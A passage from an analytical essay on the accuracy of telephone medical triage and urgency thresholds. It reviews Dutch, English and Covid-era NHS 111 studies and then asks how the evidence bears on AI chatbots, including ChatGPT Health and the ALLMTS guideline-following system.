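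The two reviews also differ in what happens if the reviewer does nothing. A Dutch nurse sees the software's urgency level on the screen during the first call, and it stands unless she changes it. Nurses changed the level from urgent to non-urgent, or the reverse, in only 13% of the chest-pain calls. An English clinician starts a new assessment, possibly after the symptoms have changed, and has to choose a level at the end. The clinicians changed the level in 85% of the calls, though some changes were as small as from one hour to two.

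Professional background may matter as well. Graversen and colleagues found that Danish GPs undertriaged more and overtriaged less than nurses using software. *Ease pediatric emergency department crowding in Switzerland with high-quality telephone triage* reports a similar pattern in calls about children. Peer reviewers found overtriage in 2.0% of calls handled by paediatricians and 2.5% of those handled by paediatric nurses, but 6.8% of those handled by non-paediatricians. Undertriage showed the opposite pattern, although the evidence is weak because only 21 calls were undertriaged in total. People who know a field well seem readier to say that something is harmless. They are usually right, but this also gives them more chances to miss an emergency. This is only a tendency, since clinically trained people in the Dutch chest-pain study were more cautious than the software.

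The last reason is that the studies differ in which calls reach the reviewer. Every Dutch chest-pain call had a nurse on the line, including those that the protocol would have closed with advice. In England, NHS 111 sends about 24% of calls straight to emergency care and closes about 15% with self-care advice, and almost none of these get a second assessment. Clinicians therefore see the remaining calls, without the most obvious emergencies. In the American study, nurses chose which calls to pass on and were told to do so mainly when the protocol recommended immediate care. It recommended immediate care in 73% of the calls, so the physicians mostly saw cases whose urgency they could only lower.

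This selection also makes the English advisors look better, because their 93.5% sensitivity covers only the calls they passed on. If an advisor told someone with a serious illness to look after themselves and ended the call, the data do not include that mistake. The English study cites earlier research on NHS 111 in which 11% of the people advised to self-care went to an emergency department within 48 hours, and staff there judged 88% of those to have urgent needs. The linked data therefore show that clinicians lowered some ratings they should have left alone, but not that a health advisor working alone would be safer than a clinician working alone.

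### Breathlessness and suspected stroke

If the main reason were how many errors the protocol leaves to correct, reviewers should raise sensitivity wherever a protocol misses many serious cases. Two more Dutch studies of the same software provide a test. *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack* (Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues, 2020) covers callers with signs of a stroke or of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode whose symptoms pass. *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath* (Spek, Venekamp and colleagues, 2024) covers adults who were short of breath.

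| | Chest pain | Suspected stroke | Breathlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers | 2,023 | 1,269 | 1,833 |
| Share with a serious condition | 14% | 55% | 17% |
| Share of overrides that went up | 83% | 67% | 41% |
| Sensitivity, protocol | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Sensitivity, after overrides | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Specificity, protocol | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Specificity, after overrides | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

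The results for suspected stroke follow the chest-pain pattern almost exactly, but with far fewer unneeded urgent ratings for each serious case gained. The published rates imply about 97 serious cases gained and 46 unneeded urgent ratings, or roughly one unneeded rating for every two serious cases. This ratio is lower mainly because more than half of these callers were seriously ill. The comparison is not exact, because Erkelens and colleagues accepted a doctor within three hours as adequate for a minor stroke or a transient attack.

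The overrides may have made triage less efficient, since specificity fell by about as much as it did for chest pain. Erkelens and colleagues suggest that the overrides improved safety without reducing efficiency, because the confidence intervals for specificity overlap. I find this unconvincing because both figures describe the same callers, so the overlap does not show that the difference is due to chance.

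The pattern does not hold for breathlessness. The protocol rated 44% of the serious cases too low, which left more room for correction than in either of the other groups, yet reviewers lowered ratings more often than they raised them. Of the 305 serious cases, 170 had an urgent rating before review and 165 after, a difference in sensitivity that could easily be due to chance. The review also removed unneeded urgent ratings from about 63 people without a serious condition, which saved some resources.

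Spek and colleagues suggest that nurses are afraid of missing a heart attack, because missed heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths account for most of the disasters at these services. Nurses presumably know that many callers with possible strokes are seriously ill. Neither reason applies to breathlessness. This explanation fits the numbers, but it remains a guess because nobody in these studies asked the nurses why they changed a rating.

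The pandemic is another possible explanation, because the calls about breathlessness date from September 2020 to August 2021. Nurses who heard dozens of mild Covid cases a day might have come to expect the next caller to have a mild case too. An earlier comparison of spring 2019 with spring 2020 by Spek and colleagues is evidence against this, at least in part. The final rating was already less sensitive for breathlessness than for chest discomfort before the pandemic (0.64 against 0.77), and it remained so in the first wave (0.60 against 0.85). However, that comparison covers only final ratings, so it cannot show whether nurses were already lowering the protocol's urgency ratings before Covid.

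The protocol scored poorly partly because of how the researchers selected calls. Dutch nurses first check whether the caller's airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness are stable, and they send an ambulance to anyone who is fighting for breath. Spek and colleagues included only calls in which the nurse then chose "shortness of breath" from the list, so their sample left out the easiest emergencies. The chest-pain study included 95 callers who had failed this check, and the protocol rated 93 of them as urgent. The selection of calls does not explain why the overrides went down.

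Even with breathlessness, the reviewers reduced the most serious kind of error. The protocol gave telephone advice only to 22 of the 305 serious cases, and the overrides reduced that number to 13. Sensitivity did not reflect this improvement because most of the changes were between levels that all count as non-urgent. A service that wants to know whether human review prevents missed handoffs should therefore count the serious cases that ended with advice alone, as well as all those rated below urgent.

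A service could also let reviewers raise a rating but not lower it. This would have changed little for the Dutch chest-pain callers, because the reviewers' downgrades removed about 43 unneeded urgent ratings and two needed ones. In England, the same rule would have meant promising care within two hours to at least 70,428 callers instead of 19,984. A service that relies on downgrades to cope with demand could not keep that promise, and seriously ill callers would wait in the longer queue with everyone else.

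### How much depends on who reviews the call

These figures are averages over many reviewers, and the reviewers differ widely. Sexton and colleagues found that among the English clinicians, who all used the same software, a quarter rated fewer than 38% of their calls as needing care within six hours, and another quarter rated more than 70% that way. Some clinicians may have had sicker callers, so they adjusted for symptoms, age, deprivation, time of day and service. After that adjustment, and leaving out the most extreme 5% of clinicians, the odds of an urgent rating were still 55 times higher for clinicians at the top of the remaining range than for those at the bottom. With odds that far apart, one clinician would rate roughly 88% of calls as urgent and another would rate 12% of the same calls that way. Which clinician took the call predicted the rating more strongly than any characteristic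 of the patient.

The linked hospital data show that these differences affect patients. Among people admitted to hospital within 24 hours, the odds that the clinician had rated them non-urgent varied about 16-fold between clinicians. On average, 18.6% of these patients had been rated non-urgent, so as a rough illustration, the most cautious clinicians would have given that rating to about 5% of them and the least cautious to nearly half. The odds were also more than five times as high at one of the three providers as at another, although all three employed a similar mix of staff. The adjustment can't remove every difference between the callers, and two thirds of the admitted patients rated non-urgent went home within a day, so clinicians could differ less in how often they make serious mistakes.

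Patients who were later admitted had 1.66 times the odds of a low rating when the clinician spent less than five minutes on the phone, compared with ten to fifteen minutes. In short calls clinicians may skip questions that the software would have prompted. The odds were also 1.71 times as high between midnight and six in the morning as in the afternoon, which supports the Danish finding that undertriage of high-risk calls was more common at night. But neither effect was clear when the researchers used urgency on arrival at the emergency department instead of admission.

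Practice with the software did not obviously reduce undertriage. Clinicians with more than 2,500 calls in the data had higher odds of undertriage than those with 1,000 to 1,800, though the overall relationship between experience and undertriage could be due to chance.

Reviewers may differ because each has a personal threshold that stays fairly stable. *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds* describes an experiment that estimated the point at which each nurse switches from a "green" code or lower to at least a "yellow" one. The estimate was closely related to the nurse's actual triage ratings over a year. If that holds for other services, they could measure a reviewer's threshold before that person takes any handoffs, and train or pair reviewers accordingly.

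## How sure a system should be before it keeps a case

A service that has measured its reviewers' thresholds still has to decide where the threshold should be, which depends on how bad each of the two mistakes is. Let p be the chance that a case is serious, M how bad it is to miss a serious case, and F how bad it is to hand off a case that did not need it.

If the system keeps the case, the expected cost is p × M, because keeping it is a mistake only if it is serious. If the system hands the case off, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because that is a mistake only if the case is harmless. A handoff is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

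p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is fifty times as bad as an unneeded handoff, the system should hand off any case with more than a 1/51 chance, or about 2%, of being harmful. Even a case that is 97% likely to be harmless should therefore go to a human.

The rule comes from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, who used it to work out when a doctor should treat a disease without being certain of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) uses the benefit of treating someone who has the disease in place of M. M therefore measures how much a handoff would help, which can be little even if the caller is very ill.

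The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how much worse a miss is being treated than a false alarm. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, point out that a doctor who orders a biopsy once the risk of dangerous cancer reaches 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unneeded biopsy. The Dutch nurses' overrides for chest pain led to about four unneeded urgent ratings for each extra serious case caught, so they were worth it if a miss is more than four times as bad as an unneeded urgent rating, which few people would dispute.

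A system can also look for more information before it decides. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two thresholds between which the doctor should test first. On the phone, the equivalent of a test is another question or a call back in an hour.

### When serious cases become rarer or commoner

When serious cases become more common, the threshold stays the same, but p rises for every caller. In the invented service with 80% sensitivity and specificity, 5% of callers were urgent, and so were 1.3% of those rated "not urgent". With a threshold of 2%, the service can keep the callers it rates "not urgent". If 10% of all callers were urgent, 2.7% of those rated "not urgent" would be urgent, which is above the threshold, so the service should hand off everyone.

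If instead only 0.4% of callers have an urgent problem, just 1.6% of those rated "urgent" would have one, so the service should keep every case unless it can find a better way to tell urgent callers from the rest. A rule that worked in a hospital's emergency department can therefore be far too cautious for the general public. During an epidemic, a rule that worked in summer can be too lax.

### The last referral costs more than the average one

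Services often judge how cautious they are by the average number of unneeded handoffs per serious case found. But the formula applies to the next case they might hand off, which is usually much less likely to be serious than the average case they hand off.

Harskamp, Kleton and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score*, followed 664 people whom GPs saw for chest pain at a Dutch out-of-hours service. Within six weeks, 32 of them died, had a heart attack or unstable angina, or needed a procedure on their coronary arteries. The GPs had urgently referred 157 patients and missed six of the 32. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the GPs had used a score based on symptoms, a heart tracing, age, risk factors and the GP's own sense of alarm. The last two columns follow from their counts:

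| Refer at a score of | Patients referred | Events missed, of 32 | Unneeded referrals per event found | Extra unneeded referrals per extra event found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 110 | 9 | 4 | |
| 4 or more | 186 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 or more | 293 | 1 | 8 | 53 |
| 2 or more | 388 | 1 | 12 | 95 referrals, no extra event |
| 1 or more | 523 | 0 | 15 | 134 |

If a miss is fifty times as bad as an unneeded referral, lowering the bar from 4 to 3 roughly breaks even, and lowering it further does more harm than good. The average would not show this, since it is still only 15 at the lowest bar. The bottom rows depend on one or two patients, so the exact break-even point is uncertain.

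### "When in doubt, always hand off"

Many people would reject this kind of calculation when lives are at stake. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Missing a serious case is far worse than handing off a harmless one.
2. From a conversation alone, a system can almost never rule out a serious cause.
3. An unneeded handoff costs next to nothing.
4. So the system should hand off whenever there is any doubt.

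The conclusion follows if F is zero, because the threshold is then zero too. A missed emergency is also far worse than a wasted call, and a conversation rarely rules out every danger. But if nearly every call leaves some doubt, handing off "when in doubt" means handing off nearly everyone, so the argument depends on whether unneeded handoffs really have little downside.

A handoff is a small burden on the patient if it leads to a few minutes with a nurse, but a larger one if it leads to a hospital stay. *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event* (Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues, 2022) cites a US report in which 4% of hospital patients caught an infection during their stay.

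The cost to other patients is easier to overlook. Suppose one clinician takes handoffs and can deal with six an hour on average. If calls arrive at random, vary in length and nobody hangs up, the standard queueing formula gives a mean wait, in hours, of a / (6 × (6 − a)), where a is the number of arrivals per hour:

| Handoffs per hour | Mean wait |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 20 minutes |
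| 5 | 50 minutes |
| 5.5 | 110 minutes |
| 6 | grows without limit |

Going from three handoffs an hour to four makes three other callers wait ten minutes longer each, or 30 minutes in total. Going from four to five makes four other callers wait 30 minutes longer each, or two hours in total. An extra handoff therefore adds four times as much delay when the clinician is busier. If F consisted only of this delay, and M was fifty times F at the quieter time, the threshold would rise from about 2% to about 7%.

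M can also fall as the queue grows, because a clinician who rings back too late helps less, and this raises the threshold further.

A service can reduce the effect by ringing the most urgent callers first, as NHS 111 does, or by pooling its staff. If two such clinicians share a queue of ten calls an hour, callers wait about 23 minutes, compared with 50 if each clinician has a separate queue of five. Unneeded handoffs do significant harm when a service is overloaded but little when it is quiet, so handing off every doubtful case may well be right if clinicians are sitting idle.

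### England's Covid-19 phone service

In March 2020, weekly calls to NHS 111 rose from 300,000–350,000 to 800,000, according to HSSIB. Advisors answered only about half of the roughly three million calls that month.

The NHS set up a separate line for people with Covid-19 symptoms, the Covid-19 Response Service, in just under a week. Callers dialled 111 and chose it from a recorded menu. Its nearly 6,000 newly recruited advisors led callers through a short Covid-19 assessment, at first from a paper booklet, instead of using NHS Pathways. The assessment could end in no further action, a transfer to the ordinary 111 service or an instruction to stay at home.

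The assessment referred callers to a clinician only if they were so ill that they had stopped all their usual daily activities. It had no question about other illnesses, and the NHS never added one, though it kept updating the list of symptoms. The ordinary 111 service did ask about diabetes and heart and lung disease from mid-March.

The people who designed the service expected patients to overwhelm hospitals and GPs, and feared that patients would infect each other in waiting rooms. They had little time and only a plan for influenza, which relied on handing out antiviral drugs. "No one thought it wouldn't be flu," the UK Health Security Agency told the investigators. Staff at NHS Digital often heard about new public advice only an hour or so before the prime minister announced it.

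By the formula, the NHS had a good reason to raise the threshold, because every unneeded transfer took staff away from somebody who could not get through. But leaving out other illnesses made the estimate of p worse. A service can ask about diabetes and still transfer the same number of callers if it sets a stricter standard for those with no other illness, and the callers it transfers will then be more likely to deteriorate.

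HSSIB examined the cases of four men who rang 111 that spring and later died of Covid-19:

- Vincenzo, who was 62 and had diabetes, appears in the records of nine attempted calls, three of which got through. A clinician rang back within an hour on 22 March and advised care at home. The clinician told him to ring his GP if he got worse, but the GP practice sent the family back to 111. Four days after the callback they rang 999, and he died on 1 April.
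- Ali, who was 66 and had diabetes and high blood pressure, called three times in four days. Clinicians rang back after 12 hours the first time and six hours the second. On the third call the software recommended an ambulance, subject to a clinician's check, and the clinician chose more advice for home instead. Ali collapsed and died later that day.
- Patrick, who was 60 and had multiple sclerosis, called three times. His partner remembers advisors telling him each time to look after himself at home, though missing recordings prevent anyone from checking this. A nurse he worked with finally told him to call an ambulance. He died eight days later.
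- Dr C, who was 45 and had type 2 diabetes, told a clinician that his breathing was sometimes laboured and that he could not sleep because of it. The clinician wrote "No difficulties in breathing" and prescribed an inhaler and antibiotics. His partner called 999 the next day, and he died on 3 April.

Most of the calls went through the ordinary 111 service, and three of the four men spoke to a clinician, so the narrow Covid-19 assessment alone does not explain these deaths. HSSIB found no evidence that being on the wrong line changed the advice. In several of these cases, a trained person decided that a patient with worrying symptoms could stay at home. The clinician who assessed Ali said he had been seeing many patients with similar symptoms. Vincenzo's family recalled paramedics saying they had already seen "13 far sicker patients" that day. The investigators chose these cases from accounts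 that families had volunteered, so the cases cannot show how often such decisions went wrong.

Clinicians told HSSIB that the threshold for seeing a patient in person or admitting them had probably risen, but the investigators found no document confirming this. The closest thing was a script change on 30 March, supported by a document in which the stated reason was that more people would have to stay at home as the situation escalated. Advisors had been telling callers that they could safely look after the problem at home. They were now to say, "In the current situation, the NHS needs the problem to be managed at home", which based the advice on the health service's needs rather than the caller's risk. Some families said that messages like this had put them off ringing again.

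HSSIB suggested that health leaders should understand and spell out such changes in risk tolerance. If leaders had written down the new threshold, doctors could have challenged it, and the NHS could have limited it to the places that needed it. HSSIB quotes a complaint from a 2021 article that the high bar applied to the whole country, even where demand was fairly low.

Openness also invites criticism. *Leaving Hospital* describes a January 2020 press report that an English hospital trust had told its staff to discharge patients early because of overcrowding. The trust admitted that some patients might come to harm but called the risk "proportionate". *Leaving Hospital* objects that this asks clinicians to go against their duty to put their own patients first, an objection that was possible only because the trust had put its decision in writing.

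### What happened to 40,000 callers

Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, linked the records of 40,261 adults who rang Yorkshire's ordinary 111 service between March and June 2020. Within 30 days, 3% had died or needed organ support, such as a ventilator. The service had given 74% of these people an urgent rating (an ambulance or an assessment within four hours). It had given 62% of the other callers a less urgent rating.

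| First rating | Callers | Died or needed organ support |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 15,925 | 890 (5.6%) |
| Non-urgent assessment | 11,390 | 225 (2.0%) |
| Self-care | 12,925 | 85 (0.7%) |

Handing off everyone in the self-care group would have meant about 150 unneeded handoffs for each person who became dangerously ill. If a miss is fifty times as bad as an unneeded handoff, the most that can be justified is 50 unneeded handoffs per dangerously ill person, so 150 is too many. The group waiting for a non-urgent assessment was right at that threshold.

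These figures still overstate the benefit of handoffs, because urgent care could not have saved everyone. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the usual formula counts harm twice when "serious" is defined as the outcome that treatment should prevent. In such cases they divide the harm of treating by the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents. If urgent care prevented half of those outcomes, the 2% threshold would become 4%.

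A low average can still hide people who should have had a handoff. By the published counts, 6.5% of callers with diabetes died or needed organ support, compared with 2.6% of the others, though some of this difference reflects age. Among the people who became dangerously ill, those with diabetes had 1.66 times the odds of a low first rating. The Yorkshire service asked about diabetes, so it seems to have given the answer too little weight. It was also more likely to give unneeded urgent ratings to people with chronic lung disease, a condition that early guidance based on influenza had stressed.

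Sensitivity rose from 73% before June to 86% from June onward, while specificity fell from 63% to 52%. The number of new callers per day had fallen by more than two thirds, so this looks like what a service should do when handoffs put less strain on its staff. But the software had also changed, and nobody has shown that the service deliberately lowered its threshold for handing off.

Callers who rang for an ambulance with suspected Covid-19 were sicker than those who rang 111, and 11.1% of them died or needed organ support. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* reports that the ambulance service sent ambulances to 84% of them, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of only 17%. Of those who did not get an ambulance, 3.5% died or needed organ support, compared with 1.3% of the 111 callers without an urgent rating. The risk was higher for callers left without an ambulance,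 even though the ambulance service was more cautious, because serious illness was much more common among its callers. Some of these callers were probably already dying of other causes and better off with care at home.

### Who should set the ratio

Surveys show that people disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. *A cross-sectional study of doctors', managers' and public representatives' views* (O'Keeffe, 2015) asked people in Ireland how much risk of a death within a week, preventable by admission, would be acceptable when sending a patient home from an emergency department. The median answer was 1 in 1,000 for hospital consultants, 1 in 5,000 for managers and 1 in 10,000 for public representatives. By the formula, the consultants treated one preventable death as equally bad as about 1,000 unneeded admissions, and the public representatives as equally bad as about 10,000. At least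 a quarter of the representatives accepted no risk at all, which would require admitting everyone. Only 29% of them responded, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

Clinicians can be stricter than their own guidelines. The American College of Emergency Physicians accepts a 1% to 2% risk of a major cardiac event within 30 days among patients sent home. Half of the 126 conference attendees who answered a survey by Samuels and colleagues would accept no more than 0.1%. In a 2017 survey described in *Non-ED Providers Have Surprisingly Low Risk Tolerance* (2019), emergency staff accepted missing about 1% of most dangerous diagnoses, while other doctors accepted 0.1% and patients and their families accepted one in a million. Eric Chin, who led that survey, says most patients have no idea how often doctors miss these diagnoses.

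These answers are hard to use because most of the questions did not mention the downsides of greater caution. Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018), in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, asked 313 Dutch GPs how many missed cases and how many unneeded referrals they would accept. For patients without typical symptoms, about 70% chose a maximum miss rate between 0.1% and 1%, and 75% wanted no more than 50 unneeded referrals for each heart attack or case of unstable angina. The researchers concluded that GPs could not meet both targets by clinical judgement alone.

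Both targets are also ambiguous. At the Dutch service in the table above, the GPs missed 19% of the cardiac events, which was 0.9% of all their chest-pain patients. They met the target if the miss rate is a share of all patients, but failed badly if it is a share of events. If the limit of 50 unneeded referrals per event is an average, they could have referred all 664 patients, at about 20 per event. If it applies to the last group referred, it gives the 2% threshold. Anyone who asks the public or doctors for an acceptable miss rate should therefore say what the rate is a share of and how many unneeded handoffs would be needed to achieve it.

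Harskamp and colleagues argue that science cannot determine the right ratio and that people outside medicine should help choose it. Leaving the choice to each clinician allows differences as wide as those among the English reviewers. Smulowitz, Burke and colleagues (2024) found in *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department* that, among 691 emergency clinicians in Massachusetts, those who tolerated more risk admitted slightly fewer patients than expected. Callers can decide how much inconvenience they will accept for their own safety, but they cannot see how long other people are waiting. Whoever is responsible for the whole queue should therefore set the ratio and publish it, along with the conditions under which it will change.

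A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot is badly placed to choose the ratio alone. If the chatbot sends a healthy user to A&E, the health service pays for the visit and other patients wait longer, but if it misses an emergency, the company may be sued. For the company, F is close to zero, so it has a reason to hand off far too often. If it had to pay a clinic for every handoff, it would have a reason to keep too many cases.

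## Whether the telephone evidence applies to AI assistants

Some of the telephone evidence applies to any system that rates urgency. The threshold formula works for every decision-maker, and most urgent ratings will be false alarms wherever emergencies are rare. Other findings are about human staff, such as how many emergencies nurses miss or what happens when a clinician reviews a call. These apply to an AI assistant only if it judges urgency from words alone, as a telephone service does, makes similar mistakes, and hands off to a human who can do more for the patient than it can.

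### The same task, but the user leads the conversation

Neither an NHS 111 health advisor nor a chatbot can examine a patient. A chatbot may have access to the patient's medical history, which NHS 111 advisors usually cannot see. Since July 2026, ChatGPT has been able to draw on medical records that users in the United States choose to connect, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). But a chatbot that receives only typed messages cannot hear a patient gasping for breath, as an advisor can over the telephone.

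Telephone triage and AI assistants also differ in who leads the conversation. An advisor using NHS Pathways asks about the worst possibilities first and moves on only when the caller has answered. A chatbot user starts with whatever seems important, may ignore a question and can leave at any point.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied how ordinary people fare when they consult a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots. Between August and October 2024, they gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. For each scenario, three doctors had agreed which of five courses of action was best, ranging from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they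 would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

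In the transcripts, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, 26 percentage points less than when they had the full scenario. Participants named one in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models did. So more information was lost when participants drew on the models' replies than when they described the scenario to the models.

Part of the first loss came from information users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, and the researchers argue that chatbots for patients will need to be able to interview them too.

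Telephone services use protocols to draw out the information they need from callers, but this doesn't always work. In the Dutch test with invented callers, staff skipped most of the required questions and so almost always missed the boy's head injury. Telephone services and AI assistants therefore share a weakness in drawing out information, and the telephone evidence about it probably applies to AI assistants.

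The second loss has less of a parallel in telephone triage, because a health advisor who decides a caller needs an ambulance can send one, while a chatbot's advice has an effect only if the user picks it out and follows it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they were barely able to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

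Unlike real patients, the participants were not ill and had all the facts in writing. Real patients might leave out more, or they might try harder because their health is at stake. The models are also old. An OpenAI spokesperson told the broadcaster OPB that the company had since corrected some of the problems (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). A newer model may ask better questions, but that would address only the first of the two losses.

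Developers cannot easily check this without recruiting people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients chose the right course of action in 57.3% of cases, well above the human result. Their scores poorly predicted which scenarios real people would get wrong.

### A model that follows the nurses' guidelines

If a chatbot cannot be relied on to ask the right questions, a developer could make it follow a telephone protocol. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026, *ALLMTS*) built a system that does part of this, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to apply a commercial set of 314 guidelines written for telephone nurses.

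The system starts from the note a nurse writes during a call. The model extracts the patient's age, sex and reason for calling, and selects a guideline. It then answers every question in the guideline with yes or no. A fixed rule assigns the disposition linked to the most urgent question answered "yes", so the model never chooses the urgency itself, and a reviewer can trace each result to a single question.

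The researchers tested it on 566 invented cases with 14 possible dispositions:

| Method, all with GPT-5.2 | Right disposition | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Model with the guideline to read | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| ALLMTS | 95% | 4% | 2% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right guideline. Answering the questions one by one added another five points. The model alone also did better, with 67% correct, when it chose among five broad levels of urgency instead of 14 dispositions. Some of its errors were therefore confusions between similar dispositions, which it could hardly have distinguished without the guidelines.

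The company that owns the guidelines also produced the cases, and designed each case to test a particular question in the guidelines. Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular. The 95% measures how faithfully the system follows the guidelines, not whether the guidelines are right. A model that followed the Dutch chest-pain protocol perfectly would score 100% on such a test and still rate 27% of the serious cases too low.

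The design also cannot show whether the system could handle a call, because someone has already asked the questions and written down the answers. The system treats anything the note leaves out as absent. If a nurse forgot to ask about injuries, the system would assess the boy who had vomited and fallen as if he had not fallen.

This weakness showed up in two sets of cases from other researchers, where accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that these cases needed a clarifying question before anyone could apply the guidelines. The developers are working on a version that can mark an answer as unknown, then either ask the caller or pass the case to a nurse. Until they have tested it with callers, ALLMTS is evidence that a model can do the software's part of telephone triage, but not that it can do the advisor's.

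### ChatGPT Health and the 52%

In a widely reported study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health for triage errors. They ran the test on 9–11 January 2026, within days of the product's launch, and logged the underlying model as GPT-5 mini with reasoning.

The test used 60 case descriptions, or vignettes. These covered 30 scenarios, each in one version with objective data, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and one without. Each vignette had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had difficulty getting care. That made 960 replies, each of which had to include one of four letters. Half of the vignettes had a single right answer:

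| Right answer | Replies | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 51.6% | – |

The headline that ChatGPT Health misses more than half of emergencies comes from the bottom row, which shows 33 errors in 64 replies about only two conditions. The chatbot rated worsening asthma too low in 28 of 32 replies, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, too low in five of 32.

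After peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 replies to these cases. Across all six conditions, the undertriage rate is 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is the rate for emergencies in general, because the researchers chose the conditions. Researchers also chose the conditions in the telephone studies with simulated patients.

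The 16 variants also make the test look larger than it is. A peer reviewer pointed out that most of the changes hardly affected the answers, so the 960 replies amount to far fewer separate tests. The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender.

In borderline cases, for which the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring triage levels, playing down the symptoms raised the share of replies with a shifted recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. The odds of a shift were nearly twelve times as high. In the clear-cut urgent cases, it did not increase undertriage.

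### A letter or a sentence

The chatbot had to answer using only the information in the message, choose one letter and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether these rules affected the result. They ran the basic version of the same 60 vignettes through six general models available by March 2026: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself. For two of the four formats they rewrote the vignettes in the language a patient might use, without adding or removing facts:

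| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Undertriage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's language | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's language | Letter only | 84% | 21% |

An earlier version of the paper claimed that natural conversation "rescues" triage. The revised version withdraws this as a general claim because free text produced more undertriage of emergencies in this test.

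The effect also depends on the model. In an experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 runs when it had to answer by picking a letter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Both recommended it in all 25 runs when they answered in their own words. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

Small open models differ in the same way. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) compared answer formats for two Gemma models on cases in patients' language. Answering in free text instead of picking a letter raised the smaller model's accuracy by 17 percentage points and lowered the larger model's by 10. From the models' internal activity as they processed the description, the researchers could tell emergencies from other cases equally well in both formats. The signal was weaker when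 the model picked a letter. This suggests that the format affects the choice of answer more than the processing of the case, although the model may not use a signal that researchers can detect.

The free-text replies explain much of the 50%. Every reply that counted as undertriage was rated "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". When the vignette described ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the user to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the user could not check. The scale has no level for "today", so the language models that scored the replies had to choose between "now" and "24–48 hours", and they often chose "24–48 hours".

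About 60% of all the free-text replies made the advice depend on something the user still had to check or watch for, which would be called safety-netting in telephone triage. A doctor judged 20 of a sample of 23 replies safe. But Bean and colleagues found that people often fail to take in what a chatbot tells them, so a sensible conditional plan may still fail in use. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also cannot tell how much of the difference between formats comes from the scoring and how much from the models giving different advice, because the models gave a new answer in each format.

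Clinicians disagree about the asthma case too. In the version with test results, the patient had low oxygen, a peak flow well below normal and slightly raised carbon dioxide. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite guidelines under which these are signs of impending respiratory failure. The doctor who reviewed the replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. That is one doctor's opinion, but 28 of the 33 original errors come from this case.

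So the 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but that doesn't mean they are safe. The symptoms-only asthma case got mostly low ratings in every format, and nobody in either study could answer a model's question.

### OpenAI's reply and later models

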